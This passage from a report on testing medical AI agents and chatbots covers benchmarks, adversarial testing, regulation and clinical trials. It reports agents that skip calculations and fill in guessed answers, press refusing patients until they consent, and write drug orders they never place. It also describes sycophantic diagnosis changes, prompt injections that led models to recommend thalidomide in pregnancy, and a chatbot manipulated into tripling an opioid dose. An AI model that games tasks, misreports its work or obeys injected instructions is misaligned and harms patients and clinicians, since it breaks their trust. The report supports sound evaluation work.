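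4. The software logs every step, and graders then go through a list of checkpoints. A program looks on the server for the referral itself. A language model grades the reasoning against a rubric, and other checks establish whether the agent retrieved the cortisol results. The agent passes only if it meets every checkpoint.

In a run of the hydrocortisone task that Liu and colleagues show on their website, Claude Opus 4.6 met two of the six checkpoints.

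### Recent scores

The best-known earlier test is MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that Stanford researchers released in 2025. Most take a single step, such as finding one laboratory value or placing one order. The best model at launch completed 69.67% of the 300 tasks, according to *Stanford benchmarks AI agents in healthcare* in Becker's Hospital Review. By July 2026 several models had reached about 90%, according to *Cura 1T* by Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026). They work for the company that makes Cura 1T, the model with the top score.

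*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 75 administrative tasks, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks that mostly involve analysing scans and large sets of patient data, without placing orders.

| Test | Kind of task | Share of tasks completed in one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedAgentBench, July 2026 | Short record tasks | Cura 1T, 94.0%; Claude Opus 4.8, 93.7%; Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91.3%; GPT-5.5, 89.4% |
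| *PhysicianBench*, May 2026 | Long record tasks, with 27 tool calls on average | GPT-5.5, 46.3%; Claude Opus 4.6, 31.7% |
| *χ-Bench*, 2026 | Administration | Claude Opus 4.6, 28.0%; GPT-5.5, 20.9% |
| *HealthAgentBench*, October 2026 | Data and image analysis | Claude Opus 5.5, 57.3%; GPT-6 Astra, 50.7% |

GPT-5.5 completed nearly nine in ten of the short record tasks but fewer than half of the long ones. A maker that quoted only the first figure would mislead a hospital about what the agent can do unsupervised.

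### MedCTA and its failures

Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MedCTA*, tested 18 models on 107 clinical tasks involving scans, tissue slides and reports. The models had five tools for jobs such as reading text in an image, searching for information and doing calculations, but were not told which tools each task needed. GPT-5.4 scored highest on final answers, at 31.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.3%. When the team strictly graded the whole sequence of steps, no model succeeded on any task.

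Most runs went wrong early. In 58.3% of failed runs, the first error was a broken exchange with the software, such as a request in the wrong format. In 41.6%, it was the choice of a wrong tool. The model made fewer tool calls than the reference solution in 99.2% of runs. When the team supplied the right sequence of tools, Claude's score rose to 66.4% and GPT-5.4's to 49.5%. GPT-5.4 scored higher, at 60.7%, when it had no tools and answered directly from the image.

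That last result suggests much of the trouble lay in how the models were connected to the tools. The pooled failure rates also include several small, old models, so they are a poor guide to how the best models perform. A model that can read an X-ray directly may not need a tool that describes it, so a shorter path isn't always a mistake. But clinicians reviewed 144 of the runs, from four models, and gave the reasoning an average score of only 28.5 out of 100, so the strict grading can't explain all the low scores. *MedCTA* has no tool that changes a record, so it can't measure how often an agent would place a wrong order.

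### Outcome and process

A test can score an agent's final answer or the final state of the record (outcome scoring), or how the agent got there (process scoring). On *KlinikeBench*, Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but passed only 29.4% when it also had to ask the necessary questions, use the required tools and respect limits on its actions.

An AI agent's output can look complete even when the agent did the work badly. In one *HealthAgentBench* task, Claude Opus 5 had to answer 51 questions about patient data. It skipped 24 of the calculations and filled in the most common answers from the training examples. Checking only that every question had an answer would have missed this. In *χ-Bench*, some agents had to ask patients to join a care programme. In 337 failed runs, the agent kept rephrasing the offer after the patient refused until the patient said yes, and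 the record would then show that the patient had consented.

The outcome check has to be based on the record rather than on the agent's account of what it did. In *PhysicianBench*, the most common failure in carrying out actions was that the agent wrote the right order in the note but never placed it, so a doctor reading the note would think the patient was about to get the drug.

Process scoring can be unfair to a competent agent that takes a sensible route other than the expected one. *KlinikeBench* typically requires five particular tools and four questions, and good doctors might disagree about some of them. A safety test could limit its process requirements to steps that matter on any route, such as opening the right patient's record, checking kidney function before ordering potassium, and confirming afterwards that the system saved the right order.

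Agents are weak at verifying important actions. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) scored eight agents on seven aspects of process, including verification. On the record and administrative tasks, the verification scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 out of 1. Adding software around the model improved them in nearly every case. However, a run can omit an important check and lose few points. When Tang and Wang deleted a confirmation from the log of an otherwise clean run, the verification score fell by only about 0.1. A run should fail outright if the agent skips a check on a drug order, just as it should if the agent misses an emergency.

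### Reliability over many steps and many runs

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task in about 90% of runs (0.99¹⁰), if an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. With 27 steps, the average number of tool calls in *PhysicianBench*, it completes the task in 76% of runs. To get all 27 steps right in 99% of runs, it could make only about one error in 2,700 steps.

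The success rate falls further when an agent must succeed every time it repeats a task. If each run is independent and has a 90% chance of success, the agent will succeed in five runs out of five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record will probably get most of the later steps wrong too. If errors always occurred in the same runs, ten steps that were each right 99% of the time would all be right in 99% of runs. If no run contained more than one error, only 90% of runs would be fully correct. So when errors cluster, fewer runs fail for the same accuracy per step, but each failed run does more damage. An agent can also notice and repair a mistake, which multiplying the accuracies of the steps doesn't account for.

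Long jobs can also make each step harder. GPT-5.5 completed 32% of *χ-Bench*'s insurance reviews when given them one at a time, but 2.7% when given all 25 in one session. It tended to open many cases and finish few. Newer models may cope better. In *HealthAgentBench*, Claude Opus 5 answered 48 of the 51 data questions correctly when they were split into five smaller tasks, but 27 when they came all together. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly both ways.

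Results from repeated runs of the same task are also correlated, because some tasks are harder than others. Liu and colleagues ran every *PhysicianBench* task three times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 46.3% of runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have succeeded all three times on about 10% of them, but it did so on 28%. The published figures imply that it solved 28 of the 100 tasks every time, 21 twice, 13 once and 38 never. A hospital could quickly identify the 38 tasks the agent never solved and keep it away from them. The 34 it solved once or twice are more dangerous, because one successful demonstration would suggest that the agent can do them.

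Some papers report the chance of at least one success in three tries, which for GPT-5.5 was 57.4%. That measure is reasonable for programmers, who can discard failed attempts, but in a clinic a failed attempt may already have ordered a drug, and a second try may order it again. The share of tasks that an agent completes on every try is more useful for clinical work, but many tests can't provide it. *MedCTA*, *HealthAgentBench* and the main *KlinikeBench* comparison ran each task once per model, and *TeleMedBench* repeated its runs mainly in a separate stability study.

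### What a certificate would have to name

An agent's score depends on both the model and the software around it, which passes on the model's requests, keeps track of the task and handles errors. Tang and Wang ran GPT-5.5 on 20 *PhysicianBench* tasks with five versions of this software. The chance of at least one success in three attempts ranged from 25% to 72%. The small sample may exaggerate the gap, since on all 100 tasks the best version raised the figure only from 38% to 45%. But Liu and colleagues had reported 57.4% for the same model, tasks and measure. Differences in settings, such as how long each team let the model reason, probably explain the discrepancy.

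*Medmarks* (2026) reports that adding a memory raised GPT-4.1's score from 91% to 98% on a later version of MedAgentBench. An agent that remembers earlier cases may behave differently after six months of use, even if nobody has updated the model.

A certificate that named only the model would therefore say little about the product. For the potassium agent, it might contain these entries:

| Item | Possible entry |
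| --- | --- |
| Model version | The exact release and settings, the surrounding software and any memory; changing any of them requires a new test |
| Tools | Search of results, medicines and allergies; one named dose calculator; drafting of orders and messages |
| Permissions | Read the records of this clinic's patients; draft orders for potassium tablets and repeat blood tests; never change or delete existing entries |
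| Human approval | A clinician signs every drug order and every message before it goes out |
| Tool errors | After a failed search, try once more, then stop and alert a clinician; after an unclear response to an order, check the record before doing anything else |

The records system should enforce the agent's permissions, because a model can fail to follow an instruction, and someone may have hidden a malicious instruction in a patient's record.

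A clinician has to approve an agent's action before it becomes impossible to undo. She can delete a draft order, but it's too late once the patient has swallowed the tablet or read the message. She should see the order itself and the dated results behind it, since the agent's summary may describe an order that doesn't exist. A doctor who has to approve 80 orders in a morning will soon stop reading them, so it may be safer to let the agent book repeat blood tests alone and leave her more time to check drug orders.

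On MedAgentBench, the model on which Cura 1T was built failed mainly by choosing the right action but sending an order that the server rejected, often because of a missing field or a wrong code. A clear rejection is fairly safe if the agent reports it. A time-out is worse, because the order may or may not have gone through. Testers should cause such tool errors on purpose, but few medical tests do anything similar. In the review that Desikan and colleagues cite on contamination, 94% of the benchmarks had no test of robustness. Desikan's team has a test that removes laboratory results or vital signs from the record to see whether the agent reports uncertainty or makes something up.

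The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also raises questions about agentic devices.

### Whether a result carries over to another hospital

There is some reason to expect that an agent that can use one hospital's software could also use another's. PhysicianBench and MedAgentBench both use FHIR, a standard way for programs to exchange health records that the main commercial systems support. An agent that can request a potassium result through FHIR in one hospital can send the same kind of request in another.

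Hospitals that use the standard can still differ in their records and rules. One hospital may record kidney function under a different code, keep outside results as scanned letters, or require a pharmacist to approve potassium orders. Becker's Hospital Review reports that records from several health systems caused difficulties in the MedAgentBench work. In *χ-Bench*, GPT-5.5's success rate on insurance reviews fell from 32.0% to 17.3% when the team removed the handbook of operating procedures. An agent that relies this heavily on one organisation's procedures needs a new test when it moves to another.

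The patient records behind *PhysicianBench* and *MedAgentBench* both come from Stanford. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions about a different set of records, MIMIC-IV, but it tests whether agents can answer questions, not whether they can place orders. Desikan and colleagues suggest running an agent on records from other regions and treating a drop in performance as a sign that it has memorised one system. A drop could also mean that the second hospital's data are messier, but either way the first result doesn't apply to that hospital.

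None of these benchmarks runs a direct test, which would give the same agent the same tasks in two hospitals' software. Tang and Wang come closest, but the tasks differ as well as the software. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of the eight agents on the administrative tasks and joint fifth on *PhysicianBench*.

A second hospital could reasonably accept the first hospital's evidence that an agent interprets potassium results correctly, but it should still test the searches, orders, permissions and error handling with its own codes and approval screens. Many hospitals already keep a practice copy of their records system for training staff and trying out updates, and they could run these tests there before giving the agent access to real patients' records.

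## Adversarial tests: how systems behave under pressure and attack

A hospital that tries out an agent in its practice records system will mostly give it honest records and cooperative users. In an adversarial test, testers try to make the system fail or act outside its permitted role. People use the term for three situations, and the system should behave differently in each.

Suppose an app has just told our 58-year-old man to call an ambulance. He may reply that it is only indigestion, that his brother had the same thing last year, and that he just wants to know which antacid to buy. He is an ordinary patient with a false belief, and the app should take him seriously but keep its advice unless he adds a fact that matters. A hostile third party, such as a supplement seller, might instead hide an instruction in a web page that the app reads, and the app should ignore that instruction. The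 man may also misspell or reword his symptom without trying to influence the app. If he writes "tite chest" instead of "pressure in my chest", the app should give the same answer.

A failure rate means something different under ordinary pressure than under attack. Many patients will argue with the app, and a test that imitates them can estimate how often this makes it fail. An attacker chooses whatever is most likely to work and tries again when it doesn't. If each try has a 2% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A 2% failure rate might therefore be acceptable for arguments with patients but offer little protection against an attacker.

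### Patients who insist

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 he came to believe, with an AI system's support, that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make him worse. Two doctors whose study the AI had cited contradicted the AI, but he still refused the treatment. He relented too late and died of the cancer.

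In one experiment, a simulated patient described symptoms to one of nine models and then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis, without adding any medical facts. Across 1,391 cases, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis as their leading one in 23.2% of conversations. The rate rose to 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was a close alternative to the right one. On these harder cases, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the wrong diagnosis 10.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 15.7%. Some simulated patients claimed to have a disease the researchers had made up. Claude never accepted it and GPT-5.6 Luna rarely did, but Gemma-3-27B, an older open model, accepted it half the time.

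The models also switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5% of conversations. A patient who only expressed doubt, without naming a disease, changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one, so the models seem to react to disagreement itself. Some of these changes may be harmless, because many of the cases were hard and reconsidering can correct a wrong first answer, but adopting a false diagnosis with no new evidence is harder to justify.

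A test of sycophancy has to distinguish a model that gives in to the user from one that didn't know the right answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) does this in its longer conversations by counting only those where the model's first answer was right. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) instead shows how answers change as the pressure grows. It uses 600 dialogues in which a user starts with an unsafe belief, then appeals to personal experience, other people's opinions and outside evidence, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, 5.9% of replies to the first message supported the unsafe belief, compared with 58.5% to the second and 75.7% to the fifth. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the overall share of unsafe replies from 58% to about 44%.

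Those figures probably overstate the danger for the best current products. Most of the 20 models were open, many of them small, and the AI grader counted a reply as unsafe if it supported the belief, even if it also contained warnings. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, so the user kept arguing even if the model had just dealt with the objection. But the jump after a single message of mild pressure is too large for these choices to explain, and a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed it.

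*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can resist pressure from patients. A simulated patient spent ten exchanges asking for care that guidelines advise against: opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for sinusitis that was probably viral, or a CT scan for a typical migraine. Each of 19 models had the relevant guideline in its instructions and went through 75 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never gave in, while Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time. Newer models were not consistently better. Two physicians who read 95 of the conversations agreed closely with the AI graders about which models had given in.

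### What an average leaves out

Peng and colleagues also published each model's results by type of request. The table shows how often five of the models agreed to it.

| Model | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32% | 52% | 46.7% |
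| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

GPT-5's average looks fairly good, but the model agreed to about half of the requests for a scan. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini have the same average, although GPT-5 mini agreed to opioid requests nearly five times as often. The averages in the last column therefore wouldn't help a company choose between those two models for handling painkiller requests. Claude had no failures in 75 conversations, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%.

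What a test counts can also hide failures. In Joy and Farhan's test, 21.9% of GPT-5.4 Mini's replies were unsafe, the lowest share of any model. But 50.3% of its conversations contained at least one unsafe reply, and a single unsafe reply may be enough to persuade a patient not to seek care.

### Refusing too much

Adversarial tests, like simulated consultations, need harmless cases so that a system can't pass by refusing everything. These cases should be requests that resemble the dangerous ones.

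Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, built such pairs for a simulated care robot. They gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm, and a harmless version of each. They counted explicit refusals of the harmless versions as failures, but not needless warnings or requests for confirmation. The models' responses to the harmful instructions violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average. The median violation rate was 23.7% for commercial models and 72.8% for open ones. Fourteen models with extra medical training were no safer overall than the general models they were built from, so a maker shouldn't offer such training as evidence of safety.

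Outright refusals of ordinary medical questions seem to be rare. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions across nine languages and the older GPT-4o 0.44%, though GPT-4o refused 2% of those in Zulu. These counts include only replies that explicitly declined and gave no useful information, so telling every user to see a doctor doesn't count as a refusal. An automated grader may also not detect how little such a reply helps. In the 95 conversations that physicians checked for Peng and colleagues, one physician found that the model had avoided the issue in about 5% and the other physician found this in about 11%, while the panel of AI graders found no such cases.

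### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, a model treats an attacker's text as an instruction rather than as information. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who alters a patient's messages on their way to the model. The study used 12 medical scenarios and three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 conversations with an attack and in 4 of 108 without one. A smaller test tried to make larger models recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth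 defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack worked in all five tries on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three recommended the drug without the attack.

An attacker who can rewrite a patient's messages could probably also rewrite the replies on her screen, without fooling the model. The study therefore shows that these models did not protect patients from an attacker in that position, but not how often attackers gain that access. Agents that read outside documents are more exposed, because an attacker may only have to get them to read a document. If the clinic's potassium agent reads letters from other hospitals, its testers should include letters with hidden instructions and check whether any order changes.

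### The outside test of Doctronic

In January 2026 the security company Mindgard tested a chatbot made by Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions in a pilot run by the state of Utah. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from publicity about flaws. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), its testers got the chatbot to accept false medical information as official. The chatbot then tripled a dose of the opioid OxyContin, presented methamphetamine as a treatment and repeated false claims about Covid-19 vaccines. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said such targets were among the easiest things he had broken in his career.

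Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard wrote that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic closed the ticket again two days later. When Axios published the findings in March, the researchers said the flaws were still there.

Mindgard had tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the system in Utah's pilot. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that the pilot version is "structurally different" (*The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, 2026). He said it takes the medicine from the patient's records, can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It is limited to 190 medicines and excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Pavelle added that the manipulation affected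 only the tester's session and that a chatbot's text doesn't authorise a prescription. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also said that the findings did not reflect the pilot system. The public update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page acknowledges "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage", but adds that the pilot's safeguards make harm to "typical users" much less likely and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. In April, most members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot to be suspended, mainly over clinical oversight and the lack of consultation. The state refused. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) justifies the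 refusal on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal, and does not mention Mindgard's findings.

The company's answer about OxyContin is convincing if the system works as Pavelle says. Ordinary software outside the language model would enforce the list and the dose, much as UpDoc's calculator does for insulin, so persuading the chatbot to raise a dose would not change what the pharmacy dispenses. But the pilot AI also has to decide whether a renewal is appropriate, after asking about side effects, new illnesses and other medicines. Its list includes blood thinners such as apixaban, so a useful test would have a patient mention recent bleeding, play it down and insist on the renewal, to see whether the AI passes the case to a physician. Mindgard's test of the public chatbot can't show how the pilot AI would respond. The company says its safety work includes adversarial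 testing, but neither it nor the state cited any results for the pilot version in these replies.

The pilot's terms don't require such a test either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has a cybersecurity clause covering data leaks and software integrity. Its performance benchmarks include approval rates, agreement with physicians, requests for human review and patient satisfaction. An AI could do well on all of these with ordinary patients and still give in when a determined patient pressures it.

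### What the law asks for

In the US, a 2022 amendment to device law covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. Their makers must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, along with a list of the software components. The February 2026 version of the FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices recommends that applicants describe who might attack the device and how, and that they run several kinds of security test, including penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The maker of a general chatbot has none of these duties if it is right that the chatbot isn't a device.

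The EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Robustness means resilience to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people, which arguably covers odd wording and insistent patients. Cybersecurity means resilience to outsiders who try to exploit the system's weaknesses, for instance with inputs designed to make the model err. Until these requirements apply to medical devices in August 2028, makers need to meet only the more general security requirements of the Medical Device Regulation.

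Neither the US guidance nor the AI Act specifies how many attempts testers get, how long they have or how much access to the system they are given. A maker could stop after ten failed attacks and truthfully report that none had worked. The FDA asks makers to report how long a penetration test lasted and how independent the testers were, but it sets no minimum length and does not always expect outside testers. The AI Act does not specify who should carry out the attacks. Neither the guidance nor the Act sets a pass mark for resisting manipulation or a limit on unnecessary refusals.

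Retesting is also largely up to the maker. The FDA recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals, and both systems have rules for significant changes to a product. But neither lists a new version of the underlying language model as a reason to repeat the attacks, even though such an update could undo the resistance the maker demonstrated before release. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper does include staying within scope among the things to benchmark.

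### When the test becomes a training target

Published attacks would have the same weakness as published benchmark cases, because a model trained on them might refuse the familiar requests and still give in to new ones. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to fixed tests in general and proposes a program that generates new attacks during the test. The program reads each answer, picks from six kinds of change to the question and continues for up to five rounds. On exam questions that the models had first answered correctly, it turned 94% of the answers wrong. The most resistant model, o4-mini, still failed on 69%.

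These rates don't show how often a patient's choice of words would mislead a model. Some of the changes reversed the question or added physiologically impossible findings, so the models were no longer answering the same question. A milder change, telling the models that more than one option could be correct, is more informative about wording. It lowered the median score from 86% to 80%, but three models lost more than 35%.

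An attacker that adapts also makes scores harder to compare. Two products face different attacks, and an unchanged product could score worse next year because the attacker has improved. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of attack and the budget, keeping the actual attacks secret and having the same testers attack every product. Peng and colleagues found that five ways of pressing a model, from expressing fear to citing research, each succeeded between 35% and 39% of the time. If that holds more widely, testers could swap tactics without making the test much easier or harder.

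Secrecy would create its own problem, because a company that fails needs to see some of the conversations its system failed on to fix the faults or dispute the result. Once the testers have shown it those conversations, they can no longer use them to test its next version.

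## Experiments with patients and clinicians

Experiments with people can measure what patients type to an AI and what they do afterwards. A developer can train a model on leaked test cases, but not on what a particular patient will type or do in a future experiment. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which participants get the AI and which do without it, so they can attribute a clear difference between the two groups to the AI.

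### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in which accuracy fell from 95% to 34%. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

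Participants in three of the groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

In every group that used a chatbot, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition. The control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies that they succeeded a little under half the time. All the groups chose the right level of care in about 43% of answers, with little difference between them, and all tended to underestimate the urgency.

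To find where the loss arose, the team gave the scenarios directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
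| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants did not give the models all the facts. The team read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

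More of the loss came after the model had mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions, so participants were barely able to pick out the correct ones. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

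None of the participants was ill, and each received £2.25 for taking part. Someone with real chest pain might read the replies more carefully, or might panic. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too.

### A therapy agent that clinicians rated above therapists

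The best-known trial of a therapy agent had a much more favourable result. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could conduct a session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment. They had developed the system themselves at a company called Limbic.

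The 227 volunteers had concerns such as low mood or worry, and none reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one live, unscripted session with a licensed therapist, a language model alone, or the same model inside Limbic's clinical layer. This software screens each user message for risk, chooses the next therapeutic step, instructs the model to take it, and checks the model's draft before the user receives it.

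Afterwards, 22 clinicians trained in CBT rated anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, an established measure of human therapists' skill, without knowing who or what had conducted each session. *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, an article by a consultant at Innolitics (Giese, 2026), gives the average scores as 4.5 with the layer and 3.2 for the plain models. About three-quarters of the sessions with the layer scored above a level that only the top tenth of the human therapists' sessions reached.

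The volunteers, however, rated the AI and the therapists about the same. The two results may differ because the scale gives higher scores for technique that a reader can see in the transcript. Limbic's layer chooses each step with a decision tree based on a CBT manual, so its transcripts probably show plenty of textbook technique.

A good score for one session also doesn't show that anyone recovered. In Limbic's figures from ordinary use of its app, 52% of the people with the most exposure to the layer recovered over about ten weeks, compared with 33% of those with less. But nobody assigned these users to high or low exposure. The layer is most active in structured therapy sessions, and people who complete more of those may be more motivated or less unwell at the start.

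An earlier trial of a Limbic app is a reason for caution. In *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, 540 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression used either the app or PDF workbooks for six weeks. The app group used its material 2.4 times as often as the workbook group, but overall the two groups' symptoms improved by similar amounts.

Some researchers have measured recovery in trials of this kind of product. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that participants' symptoms improved significantly in a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at the college. In a later trial, university students in distress used a conversational AI platform, attended group therapy in person or stayed on a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety was lower with the platform than with group therapy, according to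 ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). These trials are stronger evidence than Limbic's that talking to an AI can help people feel better, although they tested other products. Limbic's agent has since entered the FDA's TEMPO pilot.

### Trials in working clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training followed by a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes as she writes them. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that she may ignore, or a red alert that she must acknowledge before continuing.

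*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. Independent physicians reviewed the records for errors, and Penda phoned patients afterwards to ask how they were.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network. Researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

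In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each patient, one of 21 community health workers drafted a care plan, read a language model's comments on it and could revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so no patient's care depended on the AI. The physician later rated the worker's plans from before and after the AI's comments, without knowing which was which. A software error broke this blinding for the earliest patients, so the ratings cover only those seen after the team fixed it.

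In all three studies, the AI did better when judged by people who read the records than when judged by patients' outcomes or by doctors who had examined the patients. The last row of the table covers 59 patients in the Nigerian study whose plans were rated both by doctors who read the records and by doctors who had examined the patients.

| Study | Judged from the written record | Judged by patients' health or by a doctor who examined them |
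| --- | --- | --- |
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Not feeling better: 3.8% with the tool, 4.3% without (not significant) |
| Agweyu and colleagues | 1.7 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan | Treatment failure: 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without (not significant) |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Share of plans with an error fell by 15.8 percentage points | Share fell by 3.6 points (not significant) |

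After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, though the result was still compatible with no effect. The range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which rules out a large benefit but leaves a small one possible. The unadjusted figures are slightly worse for the AI, but they needed adjusting because the two groups of clinicians worked in different places. One busy clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

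The Nigerian results are harder to explain by a small sample, because every patient had one plan written before the AI's comments and another written after them. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said after 95% of consultations that the AI had helped them provide better care. The on-site physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones.

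The comments had a similar effect on laboratory testing. They led the workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests, but also to request 27 more tests for anaemia. Of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia, the workers would have tested four under their original plans and five under the revised ones.

The physicians who read the records may have been right about some patients. They preferred the revised plans mainly for patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, which can do serious damage years later. The on-site physicians had less training, but they had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work. A trial would need years of follow-up to settle this. The research team had told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority in these clinics, yet the sample reply the team published begins with the patient's blood pressure.

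Raman and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Tiller and colleagues as evidence that good scores don't carry over to practice. That paper is an audit of the accuracy, references and readability of chatbots' answers, not a trial in live care, so it belongs with the tests of fixed questions.

### Whether a human reviewer catches the AI's mistakes

The FDA's exemption for decision support depends on a clinician's ability to review the advice, and many plans for medical agents have a clinician sign every order. These checks protect patients only if the clinician notices when the AI is wrong.

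Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, in an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
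| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

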